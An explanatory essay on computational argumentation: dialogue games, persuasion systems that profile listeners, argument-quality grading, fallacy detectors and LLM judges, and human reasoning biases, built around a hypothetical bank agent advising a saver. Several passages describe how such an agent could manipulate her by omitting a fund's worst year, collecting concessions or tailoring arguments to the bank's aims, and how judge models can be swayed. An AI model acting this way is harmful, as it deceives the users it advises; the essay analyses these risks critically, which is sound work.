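Castagna and colleagues list eleven types of dialogue that researchers have formalised. In information-seeking, one party wants an answer from the other. In deliberation, the parties work out together what to do. In persuasion, one party tries to get the other to accept a claim. A saver who asks which fund to choose presumably thinks she is seeking information or deliberating. If the bank has told its agent which fund to recommend, the agent is conducting a persuasion dialogue, and she may object less than she would to a salesman. Some designs add a control layer, in which the parties discuss what type of dialogue to have. An agent with such a layer could ask the saver whether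 she wants it to argue for one of the funds before it does so.

### Dialogue games and commitments

In 1970 the philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed keeping a public list, for each party to a dialogue, of the statements that the party has to stand by. He called this list a commitment store. Logicians and computer scientists have since designed many "dialogue games" around the idea. The details vary, but a simple game has four moves:

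- **Assert** a claim, which adds it to the speaker's commitments.
- **Challenge** a claim by asking why the other party holds it. The other party must then give reasons, which become commitments too, or withdraw the claim.
- **Concede** the other party's claim, which adds it to one's own commitments.
- **Retract** a claim, which removes it from one's commitments.

The parties take turns, and each has to respond to something the other has said. The game ends when the listener concedes the main claim, the speaker retracts it, or neither has anything to add.

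Suppose the saver and the bank's agent play this game with the following claims:

- *S*: The stable fund suits the saver best.
- *T*: She needs the money in three years.
- *L*: The risky fund can lose a third of its value in a year.
- *I*: Inflation may cancel the stable fund's gain.
- *C*: Inflation would cost her less than a fall of that size.
- *P*: Her parents will lend her the deposit, so her savings can stay invested for ten years.

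| Turn | Agent's commitments | Saver's commitments |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent asserts *S* | *S* | none |
| 2. The saver challenges *S* | *S* | none |
| 3. The agent gives *T* and *L* as its reasons | *S, T, L* | none |
| 4. The saver concedes *T* and *L* but asserts *I* as an objection | *S, T, L* | *T, L, I* |
| 5. The agent concedes *I* and asserts *C* in reply | *S, T, L, I, C* | *T, L, I* |
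| 6. The saver remembers her parents' offer, retracts *T* and asserts *P* | *S, T, L, I, C* | *L, I, P* |
| 7. The agent concedes *P* and retracts *T* and *S* | *L, I, C, P* | *L, I, P* |

The game ends here because the agent has withdrawn its recommendation. A language model can contradict itself without anyone noticing, but an ordinary program that keeps the two lists could flag the contradiction. If the bank kept the lists from one month to the next, they would also show when the agent's recommendation had changed.

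The saver's commitments may not match her beliefs, though, since she might concede *L* out of politeness and still doubt it. The rules also don't require the agent to ask whether she could wait longer than three years, so if she had forgotten her parents' offer, the agent would have won. An agent could even use the record to pressure her, by collecting small concessions and then telling her that she has already agreed to everything the recommendation requires. Her right to retract protects her against this, so a game that makes retraction difficult favours whoever planned the conversation.

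### Rules for a critical discussion

The Dutch argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst wrote a well-known set of ten rules for human arguers. Their theory, pragma-dialectics, describes an ideal "critical discussion" in which two parties try to resolve a difference of opinion on its merits. Several of the rules resemble those of the dialogue game. Anyone who puts forward a standpoint must defend it on request. They must withdraw it if the defence fails, and the other party must give up their doubts if it succeeds. Nobody may falsely present a premise as something both parties have accepted, and a program could check for this using the commitment stores.

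Other pragma-dialectical rules require judgement to apply. The parties may not prevent each other from expressing standpoints or doubts, which would rule out hurrying the saver with a false deadline. Their arguments must be relevant and their language must not be confusing. The simple dialogue game has no such requirements. If the saver challenges *S* and the agent answers that people with her instincts always choose the stable fund, the answer has the right form for a reason, so the game continues.

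Neither set of rules deals well with one-sided facts. An agent that recommends the risky fund and cites its average return has defended its standpoint with a true and relevant premise. It is up to the saver to bring up the worst year. This arrangement suits two people who know the subject equally well. Pragma-dialecticians acknowledge that their rules presuppose parties who are able and free to argue, but the saver is asking the agent for advice because she knows little about funds.

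### Modelling the listener

The rules of a game determine which moves an agent may make, but the agent still has to choose among them. Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg, in *Strategic argumentation dialogues for persuasion*, argue that the choice should depend on what the listener believes and cares about. In one of their examples, a health adviser wants a student to join a programme to quit smoking. The student may be reluctant because he expects to lose too much weight or to gain too much, and the adviser has to find out which before she can give a useful reply. In another, a hospital fundraiser stops someone near a university and guesses that he is a professor, so she tells him about the hospital's cancer research instead of its equipment for deaf people.

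The system stores a graph of arguments and estimates how strongly the listener believes each one, from 0 to 1. Opinions about an argument often fall into separate camps, so the system stores a distribution of likely beliefs for each argument. The researchers estimated these distributions by asking 80 people about each argument. The system also stores a list of concerns, such as fairness or student finances. At least 40 people labelled each argument with the concerns it affects, and another 110 ranked the concerns by importance.

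The system uses a new listener's age, sex, student status, number of children, and answers to a ten-question personality test to predict how she would rank her concerns, rather than asking her to rank them. For instance, it uses her conscientiousness and neuroticism scores to predict whether she cares more about the economy or fairness.

Before each reply, the system simulates 1,000 ways in which the conversation might continue. The simulated listener raises some of the objections that the model expects her to believe, and the system lowers or restores its estimate of her belief in the main claim as the two sides answer each other. It then scores each simulated conversation:

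$$\text{reward} = \text{concern score} \times \text{predicted final belief in the main claim}$$

The concern score runs from 0 to 1. It is higher when the system has chosen the available arguments that address the listener's most important concerns.

Suppose an agent of this kind has two replies to the saver's objection about inflation. One is that a bad year could delay her flat, with a concern score of 0.9 and a predicted belief of 0.7. The other is that the government backs the stable fund's bonds, with a concern score of 0.5 and a predicted belief of 0.8. The rewards are 0.63 and 0.40, so the agent talks about the flat. Neither factor measures whether the reply is true, or how much it should matter to her decision. If she would readily believe a falsehood about one of her concerns, the formula would give it a higher reward than a truth she would doubt.

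Hadoux and colleagues tested the system on whether British universities should keep charging students £9,000 a year. They wrote 146 arguments, and the system argued against each participant's initial view. Participants chose their objections from a menu that included disagreeing for a reason not listed. The system had to answer every objection in its first reply, but it could ignore some later ones, which is not allowed in a critical discussion. The researchers compared 126 people who talked to this system with 119 who talked to a version that picked its counterarguments at random.

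The tailored system produced a statistically significant change in people's opinions and the random one didn't. Hadoux and colleagues take this as support for tailoring, but a difference in significance doesn't establish that the systems themselves differ. The two groups' final opinions were not significantly different. About 56% of participants moved towards the tailored system's position, just under five percentage points more than with random replies, but the share who moved away from it also rose by over one point. The shifts were also small. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants who wanted to abolish the fees moved by an average of 0.27 points in one direction or the other after talking to the tailored system, and by 0.26 points with the random one.

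Winning the debate didn't guarantee persuasion either. The tailored system answered all of a participant's objections in 83% of its conversations, and the random system in 65%. Under Dung's rules for accepting arguments, the system won all of those debates, yet many of the participants barely changed their minds. One reason may be that the graph didn't contain their real objections. In about one conversation in six, the participant disagreed with something the system said for a reason the menu didn't include.

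Other studies support tailoring somewhat more strongly. Hadoux and colleagues describe an earlier system that discussed cycling to work with 100 people and chose arguments based only on those people's concerns. It was more persuasive than randomly generated dialogue. They also describe a chatbot by Lisa Chalaguine and Anthony Hunter that used over 1,000 crowdsourced arguments about university fees. People typed objections in their own words, and the chatbot found the most similar argument in its graph and replied with a counterargument that appeared to address the same concern. Unlike the system with the personality test, it took the concern from what the person had just written. It was also more persuasive than a baseline chatbot.

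### Two private graphs and a shared record

The systems described so far try to change the listener's mind but can't revise their own position in response. *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* (Rago, Li and Toni, 2023) describes a more symmetrical arrangement, in which the machine and the person each have a private graph of supporting and attacking arguments, with private scores for their strength. They also share a public graph that at first contains only the claim in dispute. They take turns adding an argument to the public graph and linking it to something already there, and neither can withdraw an argument. Each party sees what the other has added but decides for itself how strong the new argument is.

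The two parties disagree if one scores the claim above 0.5 and the other scores it below. They reveal only which side they are on, not their scores, and the exchange is resolved once they are on the same side.

The strongest argument isn't always the best one for ending a disagreement. In one of the paper's examples, the machine scores the claim at 0.336 and the person scores it at 0.712. If the person attacks one of the machine's objections with an argument of strength 0.6, the machine's score rises only to 0.42, and it still rejects the claim. If the person instead supports an existing reason for the claim with a weaker argument, of strength 0.5, the machine's score rises to 0.546, which resolves the disagreement.

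Rago and colleagues measure several properties of these exchanges:

- **Resolution rate** is the share of exchanges that end in agreement.
- **Persuasion rate** is the share of the resolved exchanges in which the other party came round to the machine's original position.
- **Contribution accuracy** is the share of the machine's arguments that would have moved the other party furthest in the machine's direction, given the other party's private graph.

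The last name is misleading, since an argument can be "accurate" in this sense without being true.

All the tests used simulated people. The program gave each party 15 arguments from a set of 30 and assigned random strengths to the arguments. It represented confirmation bias by subtracting a fixed amount from the strength the simulated person gave each new argument. In the first tests, the machine listed up to four direct reasons and the person said nothing. The machine resolved 13.9% of the disagreements when the person had no confirmation bias, 8.6% when the deduction was 0.2, and 5.3% when it was 0.4.

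The next tests used a deduction of 0.2 and a person who argued back. The researchers varied how the machine chose its arguments and how much strength it gave to the person's, with 1,000 exchanges in each condition:

| How the machine chose its argument | Strength it gave to the person's arguments | Resolution rate | Persuasion rate | Contribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The strongest | 0 | 18.8% | 79.3% | 35.7% |
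| The strongest | 0.5 | 42.2% | 31.5% | 37.5% |
| The strongest | 1 | 55.5% | 20.4% | 38.2% |
| The one with the largest effect on its own score for the claim | 0.5 | 48.4% | 41.5% | 50.5% |

The resolution rate rises steeply across the first three rows, mainly because the machine concedes more often. The share of all exchanges in which the machine persuaded the person, found by multiplying the two rates, falls from about 15% to 13% and then to 11%. In the last row it is 20%, so choosing arguments by their expected effect made the machine more persuasive.

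None of the measures tests whether the parties agreed on the right answer. A machine that gives full strength to everything it is told will resolve many disagreements by adopting other people's mistakes. Rago and colleagues also assume that both parties are truthful, meaning that they add only arguments from their own graphs, but a truthful machine can still withhold any argument that would help the other side. Real people's confirmation bias probably isn't a fixed deduction, so the percentages may not apply to them.

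### Systems that widen the user's view

An agent can also argue without trying to win. *Fostering Critical Reflection* (Weber, 2024) describes BEA (Building Engaging Argumentation), a system that helps people explore a question from both sides. It holds 73 arguments about whether marriage is an outdated institution. The user types requests in ordinary language, and the system identifies whether she wants a supporting argument, an opposing one, or a return to an earlier point. She can also say whether she agrees with an argument. If she keeps to arguments for her own view, the system suggests looking at the opposite view, but she can decline.

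To decide when to do this, BEA uses two numbers. The user's stance, $z$, runs from 0 (fully against the claim) to 1 (fully in favour). Her focus, $F$, runs from 0 if she has looked only at opposing arguments to 1 if she has looked only at supporting ones, with extra weight for detailed arguments deep in the graph. The system combines them as follows:

$$\text{score} = 1 - |z - (1 - F)|$$

Suppose the saver used a similar system and favoured the stable fund at $z = 0.9$. She would score 0.3 if she looked mostly at arguments for it ($F = 0.8$), 0.6 if she divided her attention equally ($F = 0.5$), and a perfect 1 if she looked almost exclusively at arguments against it ($F = 0.1$). For people with strong opinions, the measure rewards exposure to the other side rather than balance. Weber partly corrects for this by updating the stance as the user agrees or disagrees with arguments. If the saver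 changes her mind, the system lets her return to the arguments for her old view.

In a first study, with 51 people, users scored significantly higher when the system made suggestions. Giving them points for following the suggestions, or replacing the text chat with an animated character, made no significant difference to the score. Among the 58 people analysed in a second study, 24 of the 30 who received suggestions heard more arguments against their view than for it, compared with 15 of the 28 who did not. The difference is smaller when counting arguments instead of people. Arguments against the user's view made up 59% of those heard with suggestions and 53% without. Users accepted about three-quarters of the suggestions, and Weber found moderate evidence that the suggestions did not reduce their trust in the system.

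These results show that people will look at opposing arguments if a program asks them to, but it is less clear whether they thought harder about them. Weber points out that the score doesn't measure how deeply someone engages with an argument, and that people in the second study may not have read everything on their screens. He also reports that users spent considerably more time on arguments when the system intervened, and a follow-up study tracked their gaze. Time and gaze are better evidence of attention, but people can spend a long time looking for flaws in an argument they dislike.

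### One model of the listener, two uses

Suppose the saver mentions that she has already lost one flat because her savings fell short. An agent that remembers this can explain how a 35% loss might delay her next purchase. But if the bank now wants more investors in the risky fund, the agent can use the same information to argue that at 3% a year, her savings may fall short again. Both arguments address something she cares about, and either would probably make her feel that the agent had listened.

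It takes little work to turn one kind of system into the other. In 2020, Weber and his colleagues published a model of the user's stance in papers that included *How to Win Arguments*, which is about making virtual agents more persuasive. BEA later used the same model to decide when to suggest opposing arguments. Removing the model from every agent would prevent such conversions, but then the health adviser could not tell which worry the student has. Designers can instead restrict what the agent does with the model.

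The most important restriction is that an agent advising someone should argue only for conclusions that the reasons support. The system that discussed university fees took the opposite side from each person on whether to abolish them. That is reasonable in an experiment on persuasion, but an adviser that did this would be choosing its conclusions without regard to the reasons for them. In the fund example, the agent gave up its recommendation when it learned that the saver could wait ten years. An agent that can't do this can use what she tells it only to find a better way of arguing for the same fund.

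The agent must also decide whether to mention objections that the listener doesn't know. By simulating her replies, it can identify arguments she probably can't answer. She may have no answer because the argument is good, or because she has never heard of the risky fund's worst year. If its graph contains a strong objection that she is unlikely to think of, an agent trying to inform her should mention it, but one trying to win has a reason to choose the argument that the objection attacks. Mentioning every objection would overwhelm her, so the agent would have to select those that could change her decision.

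An agent can also use a person's concerns to choose what to discuss without using them to choose a side. Once the saver has said she is worried about losing another flat, the agent can tell her that the risky fund might cause this by falling suddenly and the stable one by growing too slowly. It can leave out topics that don't interest her, such as the funds' voting policies, while still covering how both funds bear on her worry.

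The source of the agent's information about the saver also matters. If the agent relies on what she has said, she knows what information it has and can correct it. She can't do this with a prediction from a personality test, and may not realise that the agent has made one. Hadoux and colleagues chose prediction because people lose interest when a program asks too many questions. For financial advice, though, a few questions may be enough, such as when she needs the money and how she would cope with a loss. Her answers would also improve the recommendation, while her neuroticism score probably wouldn't.

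An auditor could test for some of these differences by keeping the saver's finances and stated wishes the same while changing only her answers to the personality test. The agent might reasonably change its wording or the order of its points. But if it recommended a different fund, or stopped mentioning the 35% loss to people who seemed unlikely to ask about it, the bank would have to explain why.

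## What makes an argument sound, and how machine arguments are graded

If the bank's agent gave different arguments to people with different personalities, an auditor would also want to know whether the arguments were good. There are at least four standards for judging an argument, and an argument can meet one while failing the others.

### Validity, soundness, cogency and effectiveness

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. Logicians call an argument sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. "Every bond fund makes money every year, and the stable fund is a bond fund, so it makes money every year" is valid but not sound, because its first premise is false.

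Soundness is too strict a standard for advice. The saver's three years are a good reason to choose the stable fund, but the conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because the risky fund might do well. The standard is also too lenient. "The stable fund suits you best, so the stable fund suits you best" is sound if the fund does suit her best, yet it gives her no reason to think so.

*Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) uses a standard from informal logic called cogency. An argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable (rationally worthy of belief), relevant to the conclusion, and together sufficient to make the conclusion rational to draw. Outside formal logic, this is roughly what people mean by a sound argument. The three-year argument is cogent, though new information can defeat it, as the parents' loan did.

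An argument is effective if it persuades its audience. Telling the saver that people like her are all moving their money today may be effective without being valid, sound or cogent.

None of these properties determines whether the speaker is manipulating anyone. In the conversation with one-sided facts, the agent's argument that the risky fund would have earned more at average rates is sound even by the logician's standard. The agent manipulates the saver by leaving out the worst year and relying on her to conclude that she should buy that fund.

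Her brother, on the other hand, might tell her that the risky fund is safe because he has held it for two years without a loss. Two years is far too short to show that the fund is safe, but he believes it is and wants to help. On most accounts he is wrong but isn't manipulating her. Walton (2014) likewise says in *On a Razor's Edge* that some fallacies are mere errors, while others exploit common mental shortcuts and can be used to deceive an opponent.

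### Critical questions for an expert's opinion

Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher, catalogued the patterns that everyday arguments follow, which he called argumentation schemes. Each scheme comes with critical questions, which an argument of that pattern must be able to answer. The scheme for expert opinion is:

- Source *E* is an expert in a subject that includes proposition *A*.
- *E* asserts that *A* is true.
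- Therefore, *A* is true.

Suppose the agent tells the saver that inflation will stay below 3% for the next three years because Professor Hale, an economist, says so. She could ask six questions:

| Critical question | Applied to the agent's claim |
|---|---|
| Expertise | How good is Hale's record as a forecaster? |
| Field | Does he study inflation, or some other part of economics? |
| Opinion | Did he say that inflation will stay below 3%, or only that it might? |
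| Trustworthiness | Does the bank pay him? |
| Consistency | What do other forecasters expect? |
| Backup evidence | What data did he use? |

If Hale said only that inflation would stay below 3% provided energy prices didn't rise, the agent has overstated his view. If the agent can answer all six questions well, its argument is stronger, but Hale could still be wrong. If the agent had said only that "experts" expect low inflation, she couldn't have asked most of these questions. Walton considers failing to name the expert one of the most common faults in such arguments.

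It is less clear who has to supply the answers. One view is that an argument fails as soon as a critical question goes unanswered. Another is that the critic must first offer some evidence, for example that the bank pays Hale. In Carneades, a program by Walton and the computer scientist Thomas Gordon, the arguer has to answer some critical questions and the critic has to back up the others. The bank can easily find out whether it pays Hale, but the saver can't, which is a reason to put more of the burden on an agent than on a human arguing with an equal.

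Some philosophers think this kind of argument is weak even when the expert passes the six questions. Walton discusses Moti Mizrahi, who argues that appeals to experts are inherently weak because research has found experts to be only slightly more accurate than chance. Walton replies that Mizrahi considers only the bare form "*E* says *A*, therefore *A*" and ignores the other premises. That is a fair point about the argument's form, but only evidence can show whether experts who pass the six questions are more accurate.

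Researchers now use critical questions to examine language models. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), one model acts as a judge of another's moral reasoning. It identifies which of thirteen schemes the reasoning follows and rewrites the standard questions to fit the case. *TRACE* (2026) includes a numerical measure in its grade:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{critical questions answered}}{\text{critical questions that apply}}$$

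An agent that answered every question about Hale except whether the bank pays him would score 5/6, or 83%. It would get the same score if the only question it missed was what data he used. A simple ratio counts every answer equally, even though one missing answer may matter far more than another.

### How far human graders agree

Wachsmuth and colleagues had three people grade 320 short texts from an online debate portal. The graders gave scores from 1 to 3 for cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness, for eleven narrower qualities, and for overall quality. Reasonableness here means that the argumentation helps to resolve the issue in a way the audience can accept. All three graders considered 304 of the texts to be arguments. These are some of the results, where an α of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce:

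| Quality | α for the two graders who agreed most | Texts that all three scored alike |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency | 0.44 | 40.1% |
| Effectiveness | 0.45 | 42.1% |
| Reasonableness | 0.50 | 41.4% |
| Emotional appeal | 0.26 | 42.8% |
| Rebuttal of foreseeable objections | 0.27 | 44.7% |
| Overall quality | 0.51 | 44.1% |

This is moderate agreement at best, even though the researchers had refined their instructions after a trial in which seven graders agreed much less. A lack of training may not be the main problem, since *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020) reports that crowd workers handle the task about as well as experts. In the lecture slides *Assessment of the Quality of Argumentation*, Wachsmuth says that comparing two arguments is often much easier than scoring each one.

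The graders' scores for cogency and effectiveness had a correlation of 0.81, so texts that scored well on one usually scored well on the other. The graders estimated how persuasive each text would be, but nobody measured whether it changed readers' minds, so the correlation doesn't establish that cogent arguments persuade people. The graders may have assumed that an argument they found convincing would also convince others.

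### Can models ask the right questions?

Asking critical questions is a more specific test than giving an overall score. *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition that thirteen teams entered to build systems that generate such questions. Each system read 34 passages from real debates and wrote three questions about each. A question counted as useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the passage.

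The winning system scored 67.6%, as 69 of its 102 questions were useful. Two models that the organisers had simply prompted for questions scored 52.9% and 44.1%, and the weakest entry scored 38.2%. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) describes the winning method, in which one model proposes questions and a second, told to be a strict and sceptical judge, picks the best three. The best version used GPT-4o for both roles and proposed eight questions per passage, half of which had to follow Walton's schemes. The schemes made the questions more useful but also more alike.

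The organisers first graded the questions automatically by comparing them with questions that people had already labelled. This gave the eventual winner only 50.0% and put another team first. People then examined the questions that had no close match and found 18 more useful ones from the winner. The winning system had lost marks for good questions that were not in the labelled set.

### Recognising a fallacy

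Fallacy detectors are programs that look for known types of bad argument. Researchers test them on collections of texts that people have labelled with a type of fallacy or with "none". Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, argue that these collections make the detectors look better than they are. A climate argument that cites a talk-show host is a fallacious appeal to authority, while one that cites a climatologist uses the same argument scheme correctly. A detector has to tell the two apart, but the "none" category contains hardly any arguments that use such a scheme correctly. Annotators found only 3 among 183 texts from four collections.

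Singh and colleagues therefore had a language model write the missing arguments. For each fallacious text, it wrote a good argument on the same topic that used the same scheme. These are the shares of non-fallacious texts that four detectors wrongly flagged:

| Detector | Ordinary "none" texts | Good arguments that share a scheme with a fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, trained on one of the collections | 16.6% | 58.9% |
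| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% |

To test whether machine-written arguments are simply harder to classify, the researchers also had the model write arguments on the same topics using a different scheme. ModernBERT labelled 85.9% of these with the fallacy matching the new scheme and only 0.4% with the fallacy matching the original. It had learned to recognise that an argument appeals to an expert, but not whether the expert is qualified. The three language models showed the same pattern, though it was weaker in Sonnet 5 than in Haiku 4.5.

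How often the language models raise false alarms depends on the prompt. For the figures in the table, they were prompted to name the type of fallacy. When they were prompted only to classify the argument as fallacious or not, all three flagged the good same-scheme arguments less often than the ordinary texts. Singh and colleagues also warn that rates for specially written arguments don't predict how often a detector would err in use.

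*Follow My Lead* (2025) reports that structured knowledge about fallacies improved classification by 20.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 8.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But a model can get better at telling a misused appeal to authority from a slippery slope and still wrongly object to an argument that cites a qualified expert.

Developers can also train models to commit fewer fallacies. *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation* (2024) trains a model both to prefer good arguments to fallacious ones and to identify the type of fallacy. Compared with the best rival training method for each model, it produced 9% fewer fallacy errors with Llama 2 and 8.25% fewer with Mistral. GPT-4 identified the fallacies, and human evaluation supported its reliability. Given what Singh and colleagues found, it would be worth checking whether such training makes an agent use experts properly or just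 cite them less often. The agent could also avoid every listed fallacy and still leave out the 35% loss.

### When another language model is the judge

Human grading is slow, so researchers often have a language model grade arguments. They give the model the argument and a list of criteria, and ask for a score, a label, or a choice between two arguments. To check its reliability, they compare its grades with human grades on a sample.

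Studies comparing models' judgments of arguments with people's have had mixed results. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen et al., 2024) found moderately high agreement between models and experts on most qualities. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel et al., 2026) tested eleven models on 46 tasks and concluded that judging argument quality was the hardest skill. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 0.477 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and larger models did little better than smaller ones. Newer models may do better. Human graders also disagree a good deal, so a model that perfectly matched one set of human labels would partly be copying those graders' quirks.

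Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, compared two ways to use a model as a judge. They first asked models to label critical questions as useful, unhelpful or invalid. Agreement with people was never above 0.1 on Cohen's kappa, another scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rewording the prompt, adding examples and further training barely helped. They then asked the judge only to find a question with the same meaning among those that people had already labelled. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with human matching at 0.57, about as well as two human annotators had agreed on the labels (0.54). Because the second method relies on people's labels, it works for a fixed set of debate passages, but a bank's agent might invent arguments that nobody has labelled.

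Judge models also have well-known biases towards longer answers, answers in a particular position, and fluent or familiar prose, regardless of the argument's quality. Suppose a judge compares a long and a short argument for the stable fund in 100 pairs, each shown in both orders. It picks the long one 80 times when it comes first and 60 times when it comes second. Averaging the two orders gives 70% and cancels the effect of position, but the judge may still be favouring the long arguments for their length. A researcher could test for that by padding the short arguments with sentences that add nothing and checking whether they win more often.

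Comparing a model's grades with people's doesn't always expose a length bias, because people are also swayed by length. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (Wachsmuth, 2020) reports a length bias in a collection of human-graded arguments. A model that shared this bias would agree more closely with those graders because of it.

Researchers can test for a preference in style by rewriting an argument without changing its content. Singh and colleagues tested their ModernBERT detector this way, using arguments from Reddit in their original wording and in a more self-contained version. The detector flagged 24.6% of the originals and 26.2% of the rewrites, so wording had little effect on it. This is only weak evidence about whether wording affects the scores a general-purpose model gives to arguments.

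Singh and colleagues also used a judge. As precautions, they had a DeepSeek model check arguments written by a Gemini model, so that the judge came from a different developer, and they ran each comparison in both orders. Three people then examined 72 of the same-scheme arguments that the judge had accepted and considered 67 valid. This suggests that the judge accepted few bad arguments, but it doesn't show how many good ones it rejected.

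A bad argument may also persuade the judge. *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026) measured how well models withstand ten types of fallacy. On one dataset, GPT-4 scored 39.2% against appeals to authority and 61% to 85% against the other types. A judge with this weakness might score an agent higher for citing an invented expert such as Professor Hale.

### Evidence that nobody mentioned

A grader who reads only the conversation can't easily tell what is missing from it. If the agent argues for the risky fund by citing its 9% average return, the premise is acceptable and relevant, but whether it is sufficient depends on facts outside the text. A grader who knows about the 35% loss would judge it insufficient, while one who doesn't might give the argument full marks for cogency.

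Of the qualities that Wachsmuth and colleagues studied, the rebuttal of foreseeable objections comes closest to measuring whether an argument leaves something out. The texts also scored worst on this quality. Few included any rebuttal, so 231 of the 304 got the lowest score and only one got the highest. Even a good score offers limited protection against omissions, because graders can only look for objections they can foresee.

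Grading rules can make the problem worse. In the 2025 competition, a question was invalid if it introduced concepts that weren't in the passage. This rule keeps models on topic, but it might also exclude "How much did the risky fund lose in its worst year?" if the agent had talked only about average returns. The judge in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* likewise can't add facts to the scenario in its questions.

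One remedy is to give the grader the fund's full record and the saver's circumstances. Before reading the agent's argument, the grader could list the facts that might change the saver's decision, then check whether the agent mentioned them. Somebody independent of the bank would have to choose the record, because a grader given a factsheet without the worst year would not notice that the agent had left it out too.

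The auditor would also need to compare conversations, because a grader who sees one transcript at a time may give high marks to an agent's arguments for opposite recommendations.

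## Weaknesses in how people judge arguments

The saver has only one transcript and must judge the agent's arguments herself. Psychologists disagree about how well people do this. Many experiments since the 1960s have found that people fail simple logical tasks. For example, if every card with a vowel also has an even number, then a card without an even number has no vowel. In one review, about 40% of participants failed to draw conclusions of this form. Yet the same people do reasonably well in everyday arguments.

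### The argumentative theory of reasoning

In *Why do humans reason?*, the cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber (2011) try to explain both facts. They propose that the main function of reasoning is to produce arguments that persuade others and to evaluate the arguments others make. The traditional view is that reasoning exists to help individuals correct their own intuitions. A trait's function, in their sense, is the effect that explains why it evolved. The human foot is good for both running and walking, but walking is its main function because its shape suits walking better.

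If they are right, people should be biased when they produce arguments. Someone who wants to convince a listener needs reasons for her own side and can leave the other side to the listener. Psychologists call the tendency to find and favour reasons for what one already believes myside bias, or confirmation bias. People can also be lazy and start with a weak argument, because the listener will object if it isn't good enough. But they should be more demanding when they judge other people's arguments, because otherwise anyone could mislead them.

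Mercier and Sperber argue that even this more demanding judgement rests on intuition. In an argument of any length, each step has to strike the listener as following from the last, and she isn't aware of the process that makes it seem to follow. An agent could therefore persuade her with steps that merely seem right.

### Rejecting one's own arguments

*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) tested the theory by tricking people into judging their own arguments. In the first experiment, 237 people solved five short logic problems and wrote an argument for each answer. They then saw each problem again, with an answer and argument supposedly from another participant, and could change their minds. For one problem, the researchers told each participant that she had given a different answer from her real one, and presented her real answer and argument as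 the other person's.

Afterwards, 53% of participants said they had noticed the switch. Of those who hadn't, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of the arguments for wrong answers but only 41% of those for right answers. A second experiment, with 174 people, had similar results. In this one, participants also gave a quick answer to each problem before writing their arguments. Writing an argument rarely changed anyone's answer, and people gave up right answers about as often as wrong ones (13% and 17%). They were better at telling good arguments from bad when they thought a stranger had written them.

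People were still not very good at judging arguments. In the first experiment, 48 of those who missed the switch accepted the argument, and 22 of these 48 accepted an argument for a wrong answer. The sample was also unusual, because people who had solved the problem correctly were more likely to notice the switch and therefore be excluded from the analysis.

The switch both made the argument seem to come from someone else and made its conclusion contradict the answer that the participant now believed she had given. Trouche and colleagues think the disagreement is important. They cite earlier research in which people who agreed with a conclusion accepted most arguments for it and hardly distinguished valid from invalid ones. The saver leans towards the stable fund, so she would probably examine an argument for the risky fund carefully but accept a bad argument for the stable one. An agent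 trying to sell her the risky fund would do better to start with something she already believes, such as that her savings have to grow.

### Objections to the theory

Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument but holds that it later came to support reflective thinking and important decisions. If so, someone reading alone may be able to examine an agent's advice better than the argumentative theory suggests. Mascarenhas (2019) agrees with Mercier and Sperber that the traditional approach cannot explain how people deliberately reason about inferences, but argues that a suitable theory could meet their challenge without making social interaction central.

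Evolutionary explanations are also easy to invent after the fact. Mercier and Sperber acknowledge this and try to derive predictions that experiments could refute, such as the prediction that people reason best in discussion. But they concede that skill in argument is compatible with other accounts of what reasoning is for. For judging conversational agents, people's tendency to be easier on their own arguments matters more than its cause, and Trouche and colleagues measured that tendency directly.

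### Checking the source and the claim

People also have ways to protect themselves from dishonest speakers, which Mercier and Sperber call epistemic vigilance. One is to base their trust in a speaker on the speaker's competence and goodwill. Children begin to consider competence by the age of three, and learn to distrust ill-meaning speakers between three and six. Another is to compare a new claim with what they already believe. If the two conflict, they can reject the claim or change their minds. If a listener doesn't trust a speaker enough to take a claim on trust, the speaker can still argue for it from premises the listener accepts.

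People have little evidence for judging a speaker's goodwill when the speaker is a machine. An agent advising a saver has no face to read and earns no commission, and it can recommend the fund the bank wants to sell in the same tone as the fund that suits her. To take the bank's motive into account, she has to remember that the bank wrote the agent's instructions.

Mercier and Sperber report that members of a group decide who is clever from the strength and relevance of their arguments. This is a fairly good guide to competence among people, who usually struggle to argue fluently about things they don't understand. It is less reliable for language models, which can write fluently about a subject and still be wrong.

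People also rely on reputation. A human adviser who misleads one customer may lose others who hear about it, but the saver can't find out what the agent told other customers. The bank may also change the agent's instructions next month, or replace the model and keep the same name. The bank has a reputation to protect, but a customer who loses money in the risky fund can't easily tell whether she got bad advice or had bad luck.

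Comparing claims with her own beliefs probably works best, since it depends only on what she knows. If the agent says the risky fund has never lost money and she remembers reading about its 35% fall, she will catch the falsehood. But the agent might then reply that the report was about a different fund, and she would need to know something else to catch that. People also revise their arguments when challenged, but the agent can keep doing so as long as she objects.

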